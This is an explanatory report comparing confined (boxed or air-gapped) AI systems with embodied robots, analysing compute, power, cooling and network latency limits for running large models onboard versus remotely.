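# Confining an AI system or giving it a mobile body: power, communications, control and capability

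## What are the choices between a confined AI and an embodied one?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is software, so it needs a physical machine to run on. This may be a computer in a locked room with no network cable, a rack of processors in a data centre that answers questions over the internet, or a small computer inside a robot that walks around a warehouse. Confinement, which some writers call boxing, means running an AI so that it can affect the outside world only through a narrow channel that people watch, such as text on a screen. Embodiment means giving an AI a body, with sensors to register its surroundings and motors to act on them. People who favour confinement mostly do so for safety, while those who favour embodiment mostly say that a machine with a body can do more. Some supporters of embodiment also say that a machine cannot become intelligent without a body.

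Where an AI's computing sits, what it can communicate with, whether it has motors and whether it can move are four separate choices. A robot can get its instructions from a data centre in another country, and a computer that stays in its rack can use the internet to reach systems too far away for a robot to walk to. An argument about one of these choices often doesn't settle any of the others.

### Models, inference and actuators

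The core of a modern AI system is a model, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Developers train the model by tuning these values on data until its outputs are useful. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes models as the engine of AI systems, and uses "system" for the whole assembly of model, user interface, content filters and other components. The distinction matters for robots because a trained model is a file of numbers, which engineers can copy to a data centre or a robot if the hardware there is large enough to run it.

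The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) defines inference as the process in which an AI generates outputs from a given input, applying what it learnt in training. Every chatbot reply requires inference, and so does every arm movement that a model computes for a robot. Training can take place months earlier on different machines, so a robot that runs its model onboard needs only enough hardware for inference. That hardware is its onboard computer, the processor and memory inside the robot, which run off its battery.

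An actuator is a motor or other device that turns a computer's signal into physical movement or force. The motor in a robot's elbow is one, and so is a valve that opens on command. (To the letter, the cooling fan in a server is one too, but roboticists mean devices that act on something outside the computer's own case.)

Many of the newest robots run on a vision-language-action model, or VLA, which takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" and outputs robot movements. The policy paper *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robev and colleagues, 2025) describes VLAs as treating control as next-token prediction. A language model writes by predicting one token, or small chunk of data, after another, and a VLA applies the same method to a sequence that mixes pieces of images and text. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind makes robots independent of the cloud with Gemini On-Device*,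 Google DeepMind divides the work between a large "backbone", which interprets the camera images and selects actions, and a smaller action decoder, which turns the selected actions into movements.

### Four separate choices

Roboticists have built robots with computers both on and off the body for over half a century. Shakey, a mobile robot that the California institute SRI built in the late 1960s, had its computer elsewhere, as did the best-known robots that followed it at Stanford and in Toulouse. The roboticist Rodney Brooks explains in *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991) that an offboard computer could be the largest and most powerful one available. His own group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built both kinds of robot. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) describes Allen, a robot with sonar sensors whose control program ran on a separate computer, and Herbert, which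 carried 24 slow processors on board. The group chose slow processors partly because they drew little electricity, which matters for a robot that carries its own batteries. Allen and Herbert used the same style of control, in which layers of simple behaviours run at once and override one another, so moving the computer did not require a change in how the robot worked, at least for programs that small.

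What the AI can communicate with is a separate matter. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "action space" for the tools an AI has, the permissions that go with them and the systems it can talk to. At the narrow end is an air gap, which means the computer has no network connection to the outside. People sometimes confuse this with a sandbox, a software environment meant to limit what a program can reach. The hardware under a sandbox may be on a network, so a sandbox, unlike an air gap, depends on the software working as intended.

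Two AI systems without bodies can differ greatly in what they can reach, even if their computers sit in the same building. Google Distributed Cloud, for example, puts Google's AI services on machines at the customer's own site, and the trade publication DataCentreNews UK reports that it comes in two versions. One has no connection to Google or the public internet. The other runs on the customer's existing hardware, with Google managing the software.

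Robots often communicate by radio, so some further terms are needed. Latency is the time from an observation to the action computed from it, including any network time. Jamming means sending radio noise so that a receiver cannot make out the intended signal. Lost-link behaviour is what a machine is programmed to do when the control link fails, such as stopping where it stands. Teleoperation is a person's remote control of a machine. It uses much the same equipment as control by a remote AI, and news reports about robots do not always make clear which they describe.

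Perlo and colleagues place embodied AI in the overlap between two older categories, classical robots and "agentic" AI. Classical robots, such as factory arms, have motors but little autonomy or reasoning. Agentic AI can pursue a goal through many steps but often has no body. Perlo and colleagues also admit that the term "embodied AI" is partly marketing, meant to set recent machines apart from traditional robotics. Their classification is reasonable, but it leaves out where the computing happens, so it groups a robot that depends on a data centre with one that carries its own computer.

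The last choice is whether the machine can move around. This depends partly on the other choices, because a machine needs actuators to move itself. But it can have actuators without being mobile, like a factory arm that lifts engine blocks while bolted to the floor. A machine that leaves the room has to rely on a battery and a radio instead of a wall socket and a network cable.

### Four arrangements

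Out of all the possible combinations, four cover most of what people build or propose.

| Arrangement | Where the computing sits | What it communicates with | Actuators | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed machine | Stationary hardware | No outside network; people read its output | None | None |
| Networked data-centre AI | Stationary hardware | The internet and software tools | None; it drives no robot | None |
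| Remotely run robot | Mostly outside the robot | The robot, over a link | Yes | The robot may move; the main computer stays put |
| Self-contained robot | Inside the robot | Optional | Yes | Yes, if the body has wheels or legs |

A sealed machine is AI hardware with no outside network connection and no actuators, whose only output is what people read from it. The air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud comes close. On 22 April, Sambi (2026), the Google vice president responsible for the product, announced new capabilities that bring Gemini, Google's main family of models, to customers' own sites. Sambi described the air-gapped version as fully disconnected and running on purpose-built hardware that Google supplies. According to Google Cloud's product page, *Google Distributed Cloud*, this version needs no outside connection even for its own management and can stay disconnected "in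 perpetuity". Whether an installation is a sealed machine still depends on the customer, who could connect the computer to an internal network or to machinery without connecting it to the public internet.

A networked data-centre AI also runs on stationary hardware, but it can use the internet and software tools. It does not control a robot. A familiar example is a chat assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which can search the web while answering. Many of these systems now work as agents. The *Singapore Consensus* defines an agent as an AI that can make plans, carry out multi-step tasks and interact with its environment with little or no human oversight, for example by creating files, taking actions on the web or delegating work to other agents. Software around the model, called a harness, runs a loop in which it gathers context, carries out an action with a tool, feeds the result back to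 the model and repeats. The AI can affect the physical world only through other people's machines or through people who act on what they read.

Connecting that same data centre to a robot produces a remotely run robot, which gets its main decisions from a computer elsewhere over a link. The robot will usually still carry some electronics to turn the incoming commands into motor signals. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, released in March 2025, is an example, though the evidence is second-hand. Human Progress' *Google rolls out new Gemini model that can run on robots locally* quotes a TechCrunch report that calls the model "cloud-based", meaning that it runs in a data centre.

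A self-contained robot carries all the computing it needs to act. Gemini Robotics On-Device, a VLA that Google DeepMind (2025) released in June of that year, runs on the robot and needs no data network. By the company's own benchmarks, it performed close to the cloud-based model. A successor followed in July 2026, which Google DeepMind (2026) says engineers can adapt to a new two-armed robot within a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2*, Google DeepMind's page for the new model, gives the same figure and the same reason for running the model on the robot: many robots have to work without network delay or without any connection.

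Neither model makes a robot self-contained in every respect. A pair of arms on a workbench can run its VLA locally but stay in one place. A robot that does all its computing on board can still have a radio, and the July 2026 announcement also presents a feature that lets robots of different types communicate and share a job.

### Turing's report of 1948

The question is nearly as old as the electronic computer. The British mathematician Alan Turing considered it in *Intelligent machinery* (1948), a report for the National Physical Laboratory, where he had been designing a computer. The report was not published until around 1970, well after his death.

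Turing reasoned that a thinking machine must be possible because engineers could already imitate any small part of a man. He suggested that one way to build one would be to take a whole man and replace him part by part, using television cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, wheels and "handling servo-mechanisms" (now called actuators), along with an electronic brain. He thought the machine would be immense if built with the techniques of the time, even if the brain stayed in one place and controlled the body from a distance. It would have to roam the countryside to find things out for itself, which Turing expected to be a serious danger to ordinary citizens. Even then, it would have no contact with food, sex, sport and much else that interests human beings.

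Turing called giving a machine a body "probably the 'sure' way of producing a thinking machine", but put the idea aside as too slow and impracticable. He proposed instead to see what a brain "more or less without a body" could do, and suggested five fields: games such as chess, the learning of languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics. Games and cryptography appealed to him because they need little contact with the outside world. He had doubts about learning languages because it seemed to him to depend too much on sense organs and locomotion.

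Turing's 1948 paper already describes three of the four arrangements in some form: the self-contained robot in the countryside, the stationary brain with a distant body, and the brain with hardly any body at all. The networked data-centre AI is missing because there was no computer network to connect to at the time. Turing preferred the bodiless brain mostly for reasons of size and time. He saw danger to bystanders as a drawback of letting the machine wander, but he did not propose locking up the brain for safety.

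In his 2011 essay *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence*, Brooks observes that controlling a distant body from a stationary brain had become ordinary practice, with dozens of laboratories running robots from racks of computers or from the cloud. He also credits Turing with having "set or predicted" the bodiless direction that AI research followed for many years. "Predicted" is the safer word, because Brooks says many early researchers had never heard of Turing's report.

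Later writers developed the ideas of confinement and embodiment separately. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, the computer scientist Lampson (1973) asked how to run an untrusted program so that it cannot pass information to any program except its caller. He judged total isolation sufficient but impractical. Around 1990, Brooks argued that an intelligent system needs sensors and actuators to connect its internal workings to the physical world, because "the world is its own best model".

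### Control and capability

Two properties matter in any comparison of the four arrangements. The first is control, the extent to which people can predict what a system will do, limit what it can reach, and stop it. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* defines control more narrowly, as the ability to oversee a system after training and to adjust or halt it if it behaves in unwanted ways. The definition used here includes prediction because it is hard to set a limit in advance on something nobody foresaw. Stopping a robot usually involves an emergency stop, which brings the machine to a safe halt whatever its program is doing.

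It also matters who has control. Google says it cannot remotely shut down the air-gapped version of its product, according to DataCentreNews UK. That is a selling point for customers who fear being cut off by a foreign supplier. It also means that anyone who wants the machine off has to go through the people on site.

In the same *International AI Safety Report 2025*, capability covers both the range of tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them. A system can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. A sealed machine might prove theorems better than any mathematician but be unable to pick up a cup, while a household robot might do a hundred different chores, most of them badly. No single scale ranks one above the other, so anyone claiming that a body makes an AI more or less capable has to specify the tasks.

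## How much power and cooling does a capable AI need, and can a robot carry it?

A robot can carry a computer good enough to control its own arms, as Google DeepMind's on-device models already show. It can't carry the racks that run the largest language models, and the gap is so wide that a better battery alone won't close it. A robot's computer can hold mid-sized models, with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters, in memory but may run them only slowly.

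### A server rack and a robot's computer

AI data centres keep their processors in racks, steel cabinets about the size of a wardrobe. The newest rack from NVIDIA, the dominant AI chip company, is the Vera Rubin NVL72. It holds 72 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training and inference.

NVIDIA's guide to planning data centres uses a rating of 227 kilowatts (kW) per rack at the highest power setting, about as much as 75 electric kettles draw. This is a thermal design power, which engineers use to size the rack's wiring and cooling. NVIDIA cautions that it doesn't predict a particular job's power draw, and inference can need far less. When NVIDIA tested the rack with the language model DeepSeek-R1, it cut the power set aside for each rack from 136 kW to 101 kW without losing throughput.

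Power per rack is rising quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure* (2025) put the earlier Blackwell racks at up to 120 kW and reported plans for racks of up to 600 kW in the second half of 2027. The NVL72 isn't an outlier in its generation, since a more conventional rack with eight of NVIDIA's current servers draws about 225 kW, according to the company's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture*.

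The robot's side of the comparison is the Jetson AGX Thor, a small computer that NVIDIA sells for use inside machines. NVIDIA lists Boston Dynamics, 1X and Amazon Robotics among the companies building on it. A humanoid that NVIDIA unveiled on 21 October 2026 as a reference design for other developers also uses a Thor for computing, according to NDTV Profit's *NVIDIA's Latest Robotics Breakthrough* (2026). *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a set of speed tests for robot models, gives the Thor's power range as 40 to 130 watts. The Thor has 128 gigabytes (GB) of memory and a memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can travel between the memory and the processor, of 273 GB per second.

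For the rack, the matching numbers come from NVIDIA's product page, which gives them in terabytes (TB), each a thousand gigabytes.

| | Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | Jetson AGX Thor | Rack compared with Thor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, highest setting | 227 kW | 130 W | about 1,750 times |
| Memory (GPU memory for the rack) | 20.7 TB | 128 GB | about 160 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,400 TB per second | 273 GB per second | about 5,100 times |
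| Cooling | Liquid, which can enter at 45 °C | Heatsink, usually with a fan | |

The ratios differ because the two machines use different kinds of memory. Per watt, the Thor has about eleven times as much memory as the rack but a third of the bandwidth. A robot's computer can therefore hold a much larger model than it can run quickly.

### Why memory limits size and bandwidth limits speed

A model has to stay in memory while it runs because storage drives are much slower. *Offload or Overload* (Pohland, Foukas and colleagues, 2026), a study of robot computing from Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, reports that swapping models in and out of memory takes many seconds, which is too long for a robot in the middle of a task.

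The memory a model needs is its number of parameters multiplied by the size of each. Developers often compress parameters to 4 bits, or half a byte, for inference. At that size, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 GB. Kimi K2.5, which NVIDIA uses to illustrate the rack's performance, has that many parameters. The rack could hold 41 copies of it, but the Thor couldn't hold one. The Thor's 128 GB could fit at most 256 billion parameters, and fewer in practice, because the operating system and the model's record of the conversation also need room.

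Speed is a separate limit. A dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters for every token, has to read its whole contents from memory each time it produces a token. This gives a simple upper bound:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ gigabytes read per token

A dense model with 100 billion parameters at 4 bits takes up 50 GB, so it easily fits on the Thor. But the Thor must read the whole model from memory for each token, and at 273 GB per second it can't produce more than about 5 tokens a second. Faster arithmetic wouldn't raise that limit. NVIDIA's smaller robot computer, the Jetson T4000, has half the Thor's memory and a little over half its processing speed, but it also reads memory at 273 GB per second, so the 50 GB model would have the same speed limit on it.

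Five tokens a second is roughly as fast as people read, so it would be enough for conversation, but it would be inconveniently slow for models that reason at length before they answer. A model would take more than fifteen minutes to write 5,000 tokens of reasoning, and a robot that paused that long before acting wouldn't be much use.

Developers can partly get around the speed limit with a mixture of experts, a design in which each token uses only some of the model's parameters. For example, a model might have 200 billion parameters but use only 10 billion for any one token. At 4 bits per parameter, the model takes up 100 GB, which fits in the Thor's memory. The Thor then reads only 5 GB per token, which raises the upper bound to about 55 tokens a second. All 200 billion parameters still have to be in memory, so this design doesn't help if the model is too big to fit.

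Data centres can also reduce the reading needed per request by processing requests in batches, but this helps a lone robot much less. Once the processor has read a set of parameters, it can apply them to several requests at the same time. Pohland and colleagues tried this with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on an A100, an older data-centre GPU. One request took 1.22 seconds, while four together took 1.37 seconds. A busy data centre can fill such batches with requests from its many users. A self-contained robot mostly has only its own requests, so it has to read the full model for each one.

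### Robot models on a robot's computer

The models that move robots are far smaller than the largest language models. Xu and colleagues tested 18 open VLAs, the largest with about 8 billion parameters. All 18 fit on the Thor, so the remaining question was whether they ran fast enough.

The test used a single scene from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms. Each model received two small camera images, the robot's state and a written instruction. Xu and colleagues timed each model from input to finished actions up to 100 times and took the median. One of the models has two ways of producing actions, which makes 19 configurations. Latency on the Thor ranged from 77 milliseconds to 6.3 seconds. On a comparable AMD computer, the slowest configuration took 17.9 seconds.

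LIBERO's simulated arm carries out one action every 50 milliseconds. Even the fastest configuration would be too slow if it computed each action separately, but VLAs produce actions in batches, called chunks, of 5 to 50. A configuration keeps up if its latency divided by the number of actions in the chunk is less than 50 milliseconds. Only 10 of the 19 configurations kept up on the Thor.

The number of parameters explained just 9% of the variation in latency on the Thor. The slowest model, VLA-0, has 3.75 billion parameters and GR00T N1.7 has 3.14 billion, yet VLA-0 took 53 times as long. GR00T generates 16 actions together and refines them in a few passes, while VLA-0 writes its actions as numbers, one token at a time, with 208 tokens per call.

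The bandwidth rule predicts VLA-0's result quite well. Its parameters are 16 bits each, so the model takes up 7.5 GB, and the Thor needs about 27 milliseconds to read that much. Reading it 208 times would take 5.7 seconds, and the measured time was 6.3 seconds.

*Characterizing Vision-Language-Action Models across XPUs* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same bottleneck in π0, a VLA with a large backbone and a small action generator, much like Google DeepMind's. The action generator took about twice as long to run as the backbone and left most of the processor's arithmetic units idle, waiting for data.

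The score of 10 out of 19 probably understates what the Thor can do, because Xu and colleagues ran the comparison with optional speed-ups turned off. Better software and smaller parameters made π0.5, the successor to π0, 7.2 times faster and GR00T N1.7 2.6 times faster, but the fastest software existed for only those two models. In the steps limited by bandwidth, the optimised versions already used more than half of the Thor's peak bandwidth, so further software improvements could at most double the speed of those steps.

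However, the pass mark allows slow reactions. A model that produces 50 actions at a time passes with a latency of up to 2.5 seconds. This keeps the arm busy, but the arm may be responding to camera images that are a couple of seconds old. That delay is fine when handling a cup on a table, but less so when a toddler is nearby.

Physical robots can fail more often when their onboard computer is slower. Pohland and colleagues used π0.5 to control two small robot arms that had to hand over a roll of tape and put it in a box. With the Thor, which took 144 milliseconds to compute a chunk of actions, the arms succeeded in 80% of 20 attempts. With the Jetson AGX Orin, an older computer for robots, they succeeded in 30%. The Orin took 440 milliseconds, so the arms ran out of actions before the next chunk arrived and moved in jerks.

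A mobile robot also needs software to map its surroundings, plan and avoid obstacles. Pohland and colleagues found that a full set of this software, including the operating system, took at least 50 GB of memory, which was too much for the 32 GB Orin but well within the Thor's capacity. DreamZero, a newer kind of model that predicts upcoming video frames along with the robot's actions, was too demanding for both. It needed over 120 GB and took 19 seconds per inference on the Thor, but it has to finish in under a second to be useful. So far it has reached that speed only on several high-end data-centre GPUs together.

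### How long the battery lasts

According to Figure's *F.03 Battery Development*, the battery in the company's Figure 03 humanoid robot holds 2.3 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and lasts five hours at peak performance. The whole robot therefore draws an average of 460 watts. If its computer drew 130 watts, like a Thor at its highest setting, computing would take 28% of the total, leaving 330 watts for the motors, sensors and other electronics.

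The same battery would power a 120 kW Blackwell rack for about 70 seconds, or a Vera Rubin rack at its full rating for 36 seconds.

Comparing a robot with a whole rack is a little unfair, since a rack serves many users at once and a robot needs to run the model only for itself. The smallest part of the rack that could hold a trillion-parameter model is two GPUs, which have 576 GB of memory in total. The model needs 500 GB at 4 bits per parameter. NVIDIA assumes 1,800 watts per GPU for a four-GPU server in its June 2026 datasheet. At that rate, two GPUs would draw 3.6 kW, and with another 330 watts for the body, Figure's battery would last about 35 minutes.

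So a humanoid could in principle power a very large model for about half an hour, if its designers found room for the hardware and a way to cool it. A parked electric car with a 75 kWh battery could run the same pair of GPUs for about twenty hours. People who say that a robot can't carry a large AI usually mean a robot of human size or smaller.

For small robots, the computer can be the largest drain on the battery. Pohland and colleagues measured the power that onboard computers drew while running robot software, then calculated the effect on the Stretch 3, a wheeled robot with one arm. Its battery holds 216 watt-hours, and its motors and sensors draw 30 watts. If it sent all its computing elsewhere, it would need only a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a credit card, to transmit its data. The Raspberry Pi would draw about 6 watts, so the robot would draw 36 watts in total and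 run for six hours.

Pohland and colleagues put the gain in running time over a large onboard GPU at up to 160%, or several hours. This implies that the robot would last about 2.3 hours with the GPU on board, and that the computer draws about 64 watts, twice as much as the rest of the robot. These running times are estimates from measured power and were not checked by draining the batteries.

A humanoid would gain much less. If Figure 03 replaced a 130-watt computer with a 6-watt one, it would run for about 6.8 hours instead of five, or 37% longer. Most of its energy goes into moving a heavy body, so moving the computing elsewhere saves a smaller share. In both cases the robot is also subject to network delays, and the computing uses electricity at the data centre instead, where consumption may be higher or lower.

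Measurements of the energy used per task conflict. Zhou, Chen and colleagues ran π0 on several processors with a power meter attached. For the test workload, the Thor used 1.28 kilojoules, the slow Orin used 1.87, and an RTX 4090, a powerful desktop graphics card, used 2.40. The card used the most energy even though it was more than twice as fast as the Thor. *EcoVLA* by Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2026), however, reports that the RTX 4090 can use less energy per action than the Orin because it finishes the work almost ten times sooner. Which processor uses less energy seems to depend on the model and the software, so a low power rating doesn't guarantee low energy use.

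Batteries limit how far a robot can get from a charger more than they limit how many hours it can work. Boston Dynamics' *Embodied Manufacturing Intelligence* (2025), a sales sheet for its humanoid Atlas, gives a battery life of four hours, or two with heavy lifting. Atlas can walk to a charging station and swap its own battery in three minutes. Charging takes an hour and a half, so even during heavy lifting, one battery can fully charge while the other is in use. If those figures hold up in a real factory, Atlas would lose only about 2% of its working time to battery swaps when doing heavy lifting, and less otherwise. Away from the charging station, it would have only the charge it carried, which also affects how hard a runaway robot would be to stop.

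### Getting rid of the heat

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, which the computer has to get rid of as fast as it draws power, or its chips overheat. Most of the energy a robot's motors use also becomes heat that has to be removed, except for what goes into lifting things.

A human-sized robot can lose roughly 400 watts of heat through its surface in a room at 25 °C if its casing is at 45 °C, which is warm but safe to touch briefly. This estimate assumes still air and a surface area of two square metres, about that of a large adult. In still air, a surface loses around 10 watts per square metre for each degree that it is warmer than its surroundings, about half through air currents and half as infrared radiation.

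That's close to Figure 03's average of 460 watts, so a working humanoid is already near the limit of the heat its casing could shed without fans. The limit drops on a hot day. Boston Dynamics rates Atlas for use in up to 40 °C, and at that temperature a 45 °C casing would shed only 100 watts, less than a Thor produces at full power.

Fans let a robot shed much more heat. Air that warms by 15 °C as it passes through a robot carries away about 18 watts for every litre per second. A 130-watt computer therefore needs about 7 litres per second, which a small fan can supply. The hypothetical humanoid with two data-centre GPUs would have to shed 3.9 kW, nearly ten times what its surface could lose in a 25 °C room. That would take over 200 litres of air per second, roughly the output of a leaf blower. Fan cooling is harder when a robot must keep out dust and water. Atlas is rated IP67, meaning that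 it keeps out dust and can survive brief immersion in water, so its designers can't simply blow outside air across the electronics.

Air cooling is barely practical for an AI rack. Removing 227 kW with the same 15 °C rise takes 12.6 cubic metres of air per second, which would blow through the front of the rack at about 10 metres per second, strong enough to sway small trees. Water absorbs about 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air for each degree it warms, so the rack needs only 5.4 litres of water per second if the water warms by 10 °C.

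NVIDIA therefore cools the Vera Rubin rack entirely with liquid, and its computing trays have no fans. Coolant flows through metal plates on top of the chips and absorbs their heat. A heat exchanger passes the heat to a second loop, which carries it to equipment outside the building, such as dry coolers (large radiators with fans) or chillers (which work like refrigerators).

The liquid can enter the rack at 45 °C, and few places ever get that hot. Heat flows from the liquid to the outside air without refrigeration as long as the liquid is warmer than the air. Chillers use a lot of electricity, so the operator saves power by leaving them off. Climate still matters, because the equipment needs the air to be somewhat cooler than the liquid. NVIDIA expects a site in Ireland to need extra cooling only in the hottest part of the year, and one in Arizona to need some for much of the year.

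Even so, a large share of a data centre's electricity does not go towards running AI. In NVIDIA's example of a 100-megawatt site, cooling and other building services use 20 megawatts, losses inside the racks take another 10, and 10 more are wasted when jobs fail, restart or save their progress. That leaves 60 megawatts for running AI.

A sealed machine needs as much power and cooling as a networked one. A sealed room containing one Vera Rubin rack still needs a power supply of over 200 kW and pipes that carry several litres of water per second through its walls. A sealed machine can also be small, such as a Thor on a desk that isn't connected to any network or other device. But confining one of the most capable models requires building something like a small data centre around it.

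### What could shift the limit

The limits on robots come from current models and chips, and both are changing. To fit on a Thor, a trillion-parameter model would have to shrink to about a quarter of its size without losing the abilities that make it useful. Developers do this partly by training small models on the outputs of large ones and partly by using better data and methods.

Gemini Robotics On-Device, a smaller model for controlling robots, came out only three months after the larger cloud-based model it nearly matched. This is a single case from a company testing its own products, and most of the tasks were for robot arms. A model that has to write software or plan a research project may need many more parameters than one that folds clothes, so the three-month lag is not a good guide for software or research work.

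Chips are improving as well. NVIDIA's newer T3000 module for robots is about half the size of the Thor module and draws about half the power, although it has much less memory, at 32 GB. But data centres benefit from most of the same advances, and their power budget is growing too. If racks reach 600 kW, the largest models may grow with them. A robot in 2028 could well carry a model as capable as today's data-centre models and still be as far behind the newest ones as robots are now.

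The human brain, which runs on roughly 20 watts, is the strongest reason to think that the limit isn't permanent. Figure's battery could supply that much power for nearly five days. The brain fits in a body, is cooled through the blood and skin, and handles language, planning and movement without an external link. A mobile body can therefore carry general intelligence, and no law of physics requires a rack of computers for it.

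The brain doesn't prove that engineers can do the same with today's chips. The bottleneck in the calculations above was moving data between memory and processor. The brain mostly avoids this because its synapses, the connections between nerve cells, both store what it has learnt and take part in the computing. Some chip designers are trying to combine memory and processing in a similar way. Until they succeed with large models, a robot that needs the abilities of the largest models will have to access them over a communications link.

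## Can a stationary AI control a moving robot from a distance?

A stationary AI can control a moving robot from a distance, provided the robot keeps its own balance and the task allows for a delay of a few tenths of a second. Google DeepMind ran robot arms this way in 2025. A server in the same building can respond sooner than a computer inside the robot, because its faster chips save more time than the network adds. Remote control gets harder as the distance grows. People on Earth have driven slow vehicles on the Moon, but a rover on Mars has to steer around rocks by itself.

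### Where the time goes

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PhyAI*, a paper on software for running robot models, divide latency into five parts:

latency = observation + transfer + queueing + inference + actuation

Observation is the time the sensors take to capture the scene and prepare it for the model. Transfer is the time taken to send the data to the computer running the model and bring the actions back. Queueing is the wait while that computer handles other requests. Inference is the model's computing time, and actuation is the time taken to pass the finished actions to the robot's motor controller. Running the model on board the robot removes the network part of the transfer and usually the queue, but the other delays remain.

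The table below gives an example in which a robot sends camera images to a server 1,000 km away. Wang and colleagues measured the inference time for the model π0.5 on an RTX 5090, a high-end desktop graphics card. The other figures are calculations or plausible assumptions. The last step includes some time for the motors to respond.

| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 17 ms | Half the gap between frames at 30 frames per second |
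| Encoding and decoding images | 10 ms | Assumed |
| Sending images | 18 ms | Three compressed images at 20 megabits per second |
| Travel to the server | 5 ms | 1,000 km of fibre |
| Radio and routers, both ways | 20 ms | Assumed |
| Queueing | 14 ms | Half the length of one earlier request |
| Inference | 29 ms | Measured |
| Return of the actions | 6 ms | 1,000 km of fibre, plus 1 ms to send the data |
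| Movement | 20 ms | Assumed |
| Total | 139 ms | |

Only 10 of the 139 milliseconds come from the distance. If the robot ran the same model on a Jetson AGX Thor, inference would take 108 milliseconds instead of 29, but the robot would skip the encoding, the network and the queue. The total would be 145 milliseconds, nearly the same. With a slightly worse connection, the onboard computer would be faster.

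The time needed to send the images depends heavily on the connection. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) calculates network time as a fixed delay plus the amount of data divided by the bandwidth. Its standard robot has three cameras, whose small images total about 450 kilobytes uncompressed. A gigabit cable carries that in 3.6 milliseconds, while a mobile connection with an upload speed of 20 megabits per second takes 180 milliseconds. The example above assumes that the robot compresses the images to a tenth of their size. The reply is much smaller, at about 3 kilobytes for fifty actions for a pair of arms.

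How long a robot's request waits is partly a business decision. Processing requests in batches gets more work out of each processor, but every robot in a batch has to wait for the whole batch to finish. On a data-centre GPU, Wang and colleagues ran a single π0.5 request in 23 milliseconds and a batch of 32 in 320 milliseconds. Batching more than doubled the GPU's output, from 44 to 100 requests a second, but made each robot wait 14 times as long. An operator who wants robots to react quickly therefore has to leave some of an expensive processor's capacity unused.

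### The limits set by distance

No signal can travel faster than light. In glass fibre, light travels at about 200,000 km per second, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so a round trip to a server 1,000 km away takes at least 10 milliseconds. The actual delay is longer because cables rarely run straight and routers add delay.

During the delay, a robot moves without the benefit of the newest instructions. The distance it covers is its speed multiplied by the delay.

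| Link | Shortest possible round trip | Distance covered at 1 metre per second |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m of cable in the same building | 0.001 ms | 0.001 mm |
| 1,000 km of fibre | 10 ms | 1 cm |
| 10,000 km of fibre | 100 ms | 10 cm |
| Geostationary satellite | 480 ms | 48 cm |
| Earth to the Moon | 2.6 s | 2.6 m |
| Earth to Mars | 6 to 45 minutes | 360 m to 2.7 km |

With the full 139-millisecond delay of the earlier example, a robot walking at 1.5 metres per second would cover 21 cm before it reacted. A car at 30 miles per hour would cover nearly two metres. If a dog ran towards the walking robot at 5 metres per second, the gap between them would shrink by 90 cm in the same time. A robot can reduce the risk of collision by moving slowly, or by having its own sensors stop the motors without waiting for the server.

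### Why a robot has to keep its own balance

A standing humanoid behaves much like an upside-down pendulum, with its weight high above a small base. If it leans slightly, gravity pulls it further over, and the pull gets stronger as the lean increases. For small angles, the lean θ follows the equation

θ″ = (g/l) θ

where θ″ is the acceleration of the lean, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and l is the height of the weight above the ground. An uncorrected error grows in proportion to

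exp(t/τ), with τ = √(l/g)

An adult-sized robot's centre of mass is roughly one metre up, so τ is about 0.32 seconds. The error therefore nearly doubles in 0.2 seconds and grows about 23-fold in one second. A one-degree lean becomes about 23 degrees, by which point the robot is falling over. If the robot starts out motionless, the lean reaches only about 11 degrees after a second, because the robot has to pick up speed first. Short robots have even less time, for the same reason that a pencil is harder to balance on a fingertip than a broom. With a centre of mass 25 cm up, τ is 0.16 seconds and the error grows 3.5-fold in 0.2 seconds.

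A robot can stay balanced despite some delay. People stay upright even though their muscles take a tenth of a second or more to respond to a nudge. A controller can also use the equation to predict how far the robot will have leaned by the time a command arrives, although it can't predict new pushes. A steady delay of 20 milliseconds would let an error grow by only 6%, so a server in the same building could in theory balance the robot.

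Networks aren't steady. If a connection stalls for half a second, the robot's balance error grows nearly fivefold, so a robot that relied on Wi-Fi to balance would risk falling whenever the connection was interrupted. Balance also needs little computing compared with understanding a scene, so there is little to gain by moving it elsewhere. Engineers therefore run the balance controller on board, typically hundreds of times a second. A robot with four wheels and a wide base doesn't have this problem, and neither does an arm bolted to a table, though a late command can still cause a jerky movement or a collision.

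### Slow planning and fast reflexes

The usual solution is to split control between a slow part that decides what to do and a fast part that carries it out. The slow part can be far away, but the fast part runs on the robot, close to the motors and sensors.

Google DeepMind's first Gemini Robotics model ran its backbone in the cloud and a small action decoder on the robot's own computer, according to the company's technical report, *Gemini Robotics* (2025). The developers cut the backbone's response time from seconds to under 160 milliseconds, and the whole system took about 250 milliseconds to turn an observation into a chunk of actions. The robot still carried out 50 actions a second because each chunk contained several.

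Sending actions in chunks lets the robot keep moving during the delay, but its actions are still based on old images. At 50 actions a second, the robot uses 12 or 13 actions during a 250-millisecond delay, so it never has to pause if it requests the next chunk while it has at least 13 actions left. If each chunk has 25 actions and lasts 500 milliseconds, the first action relies on an image that is 250 milliseconds old, and the last on one that is almost 750 milliseconds old. If someone moves the cup just after the camera takes its picture, the robot may not respond for 750 milliseconds. Shorter chunks make the robot react sooner but require more frequent requests.

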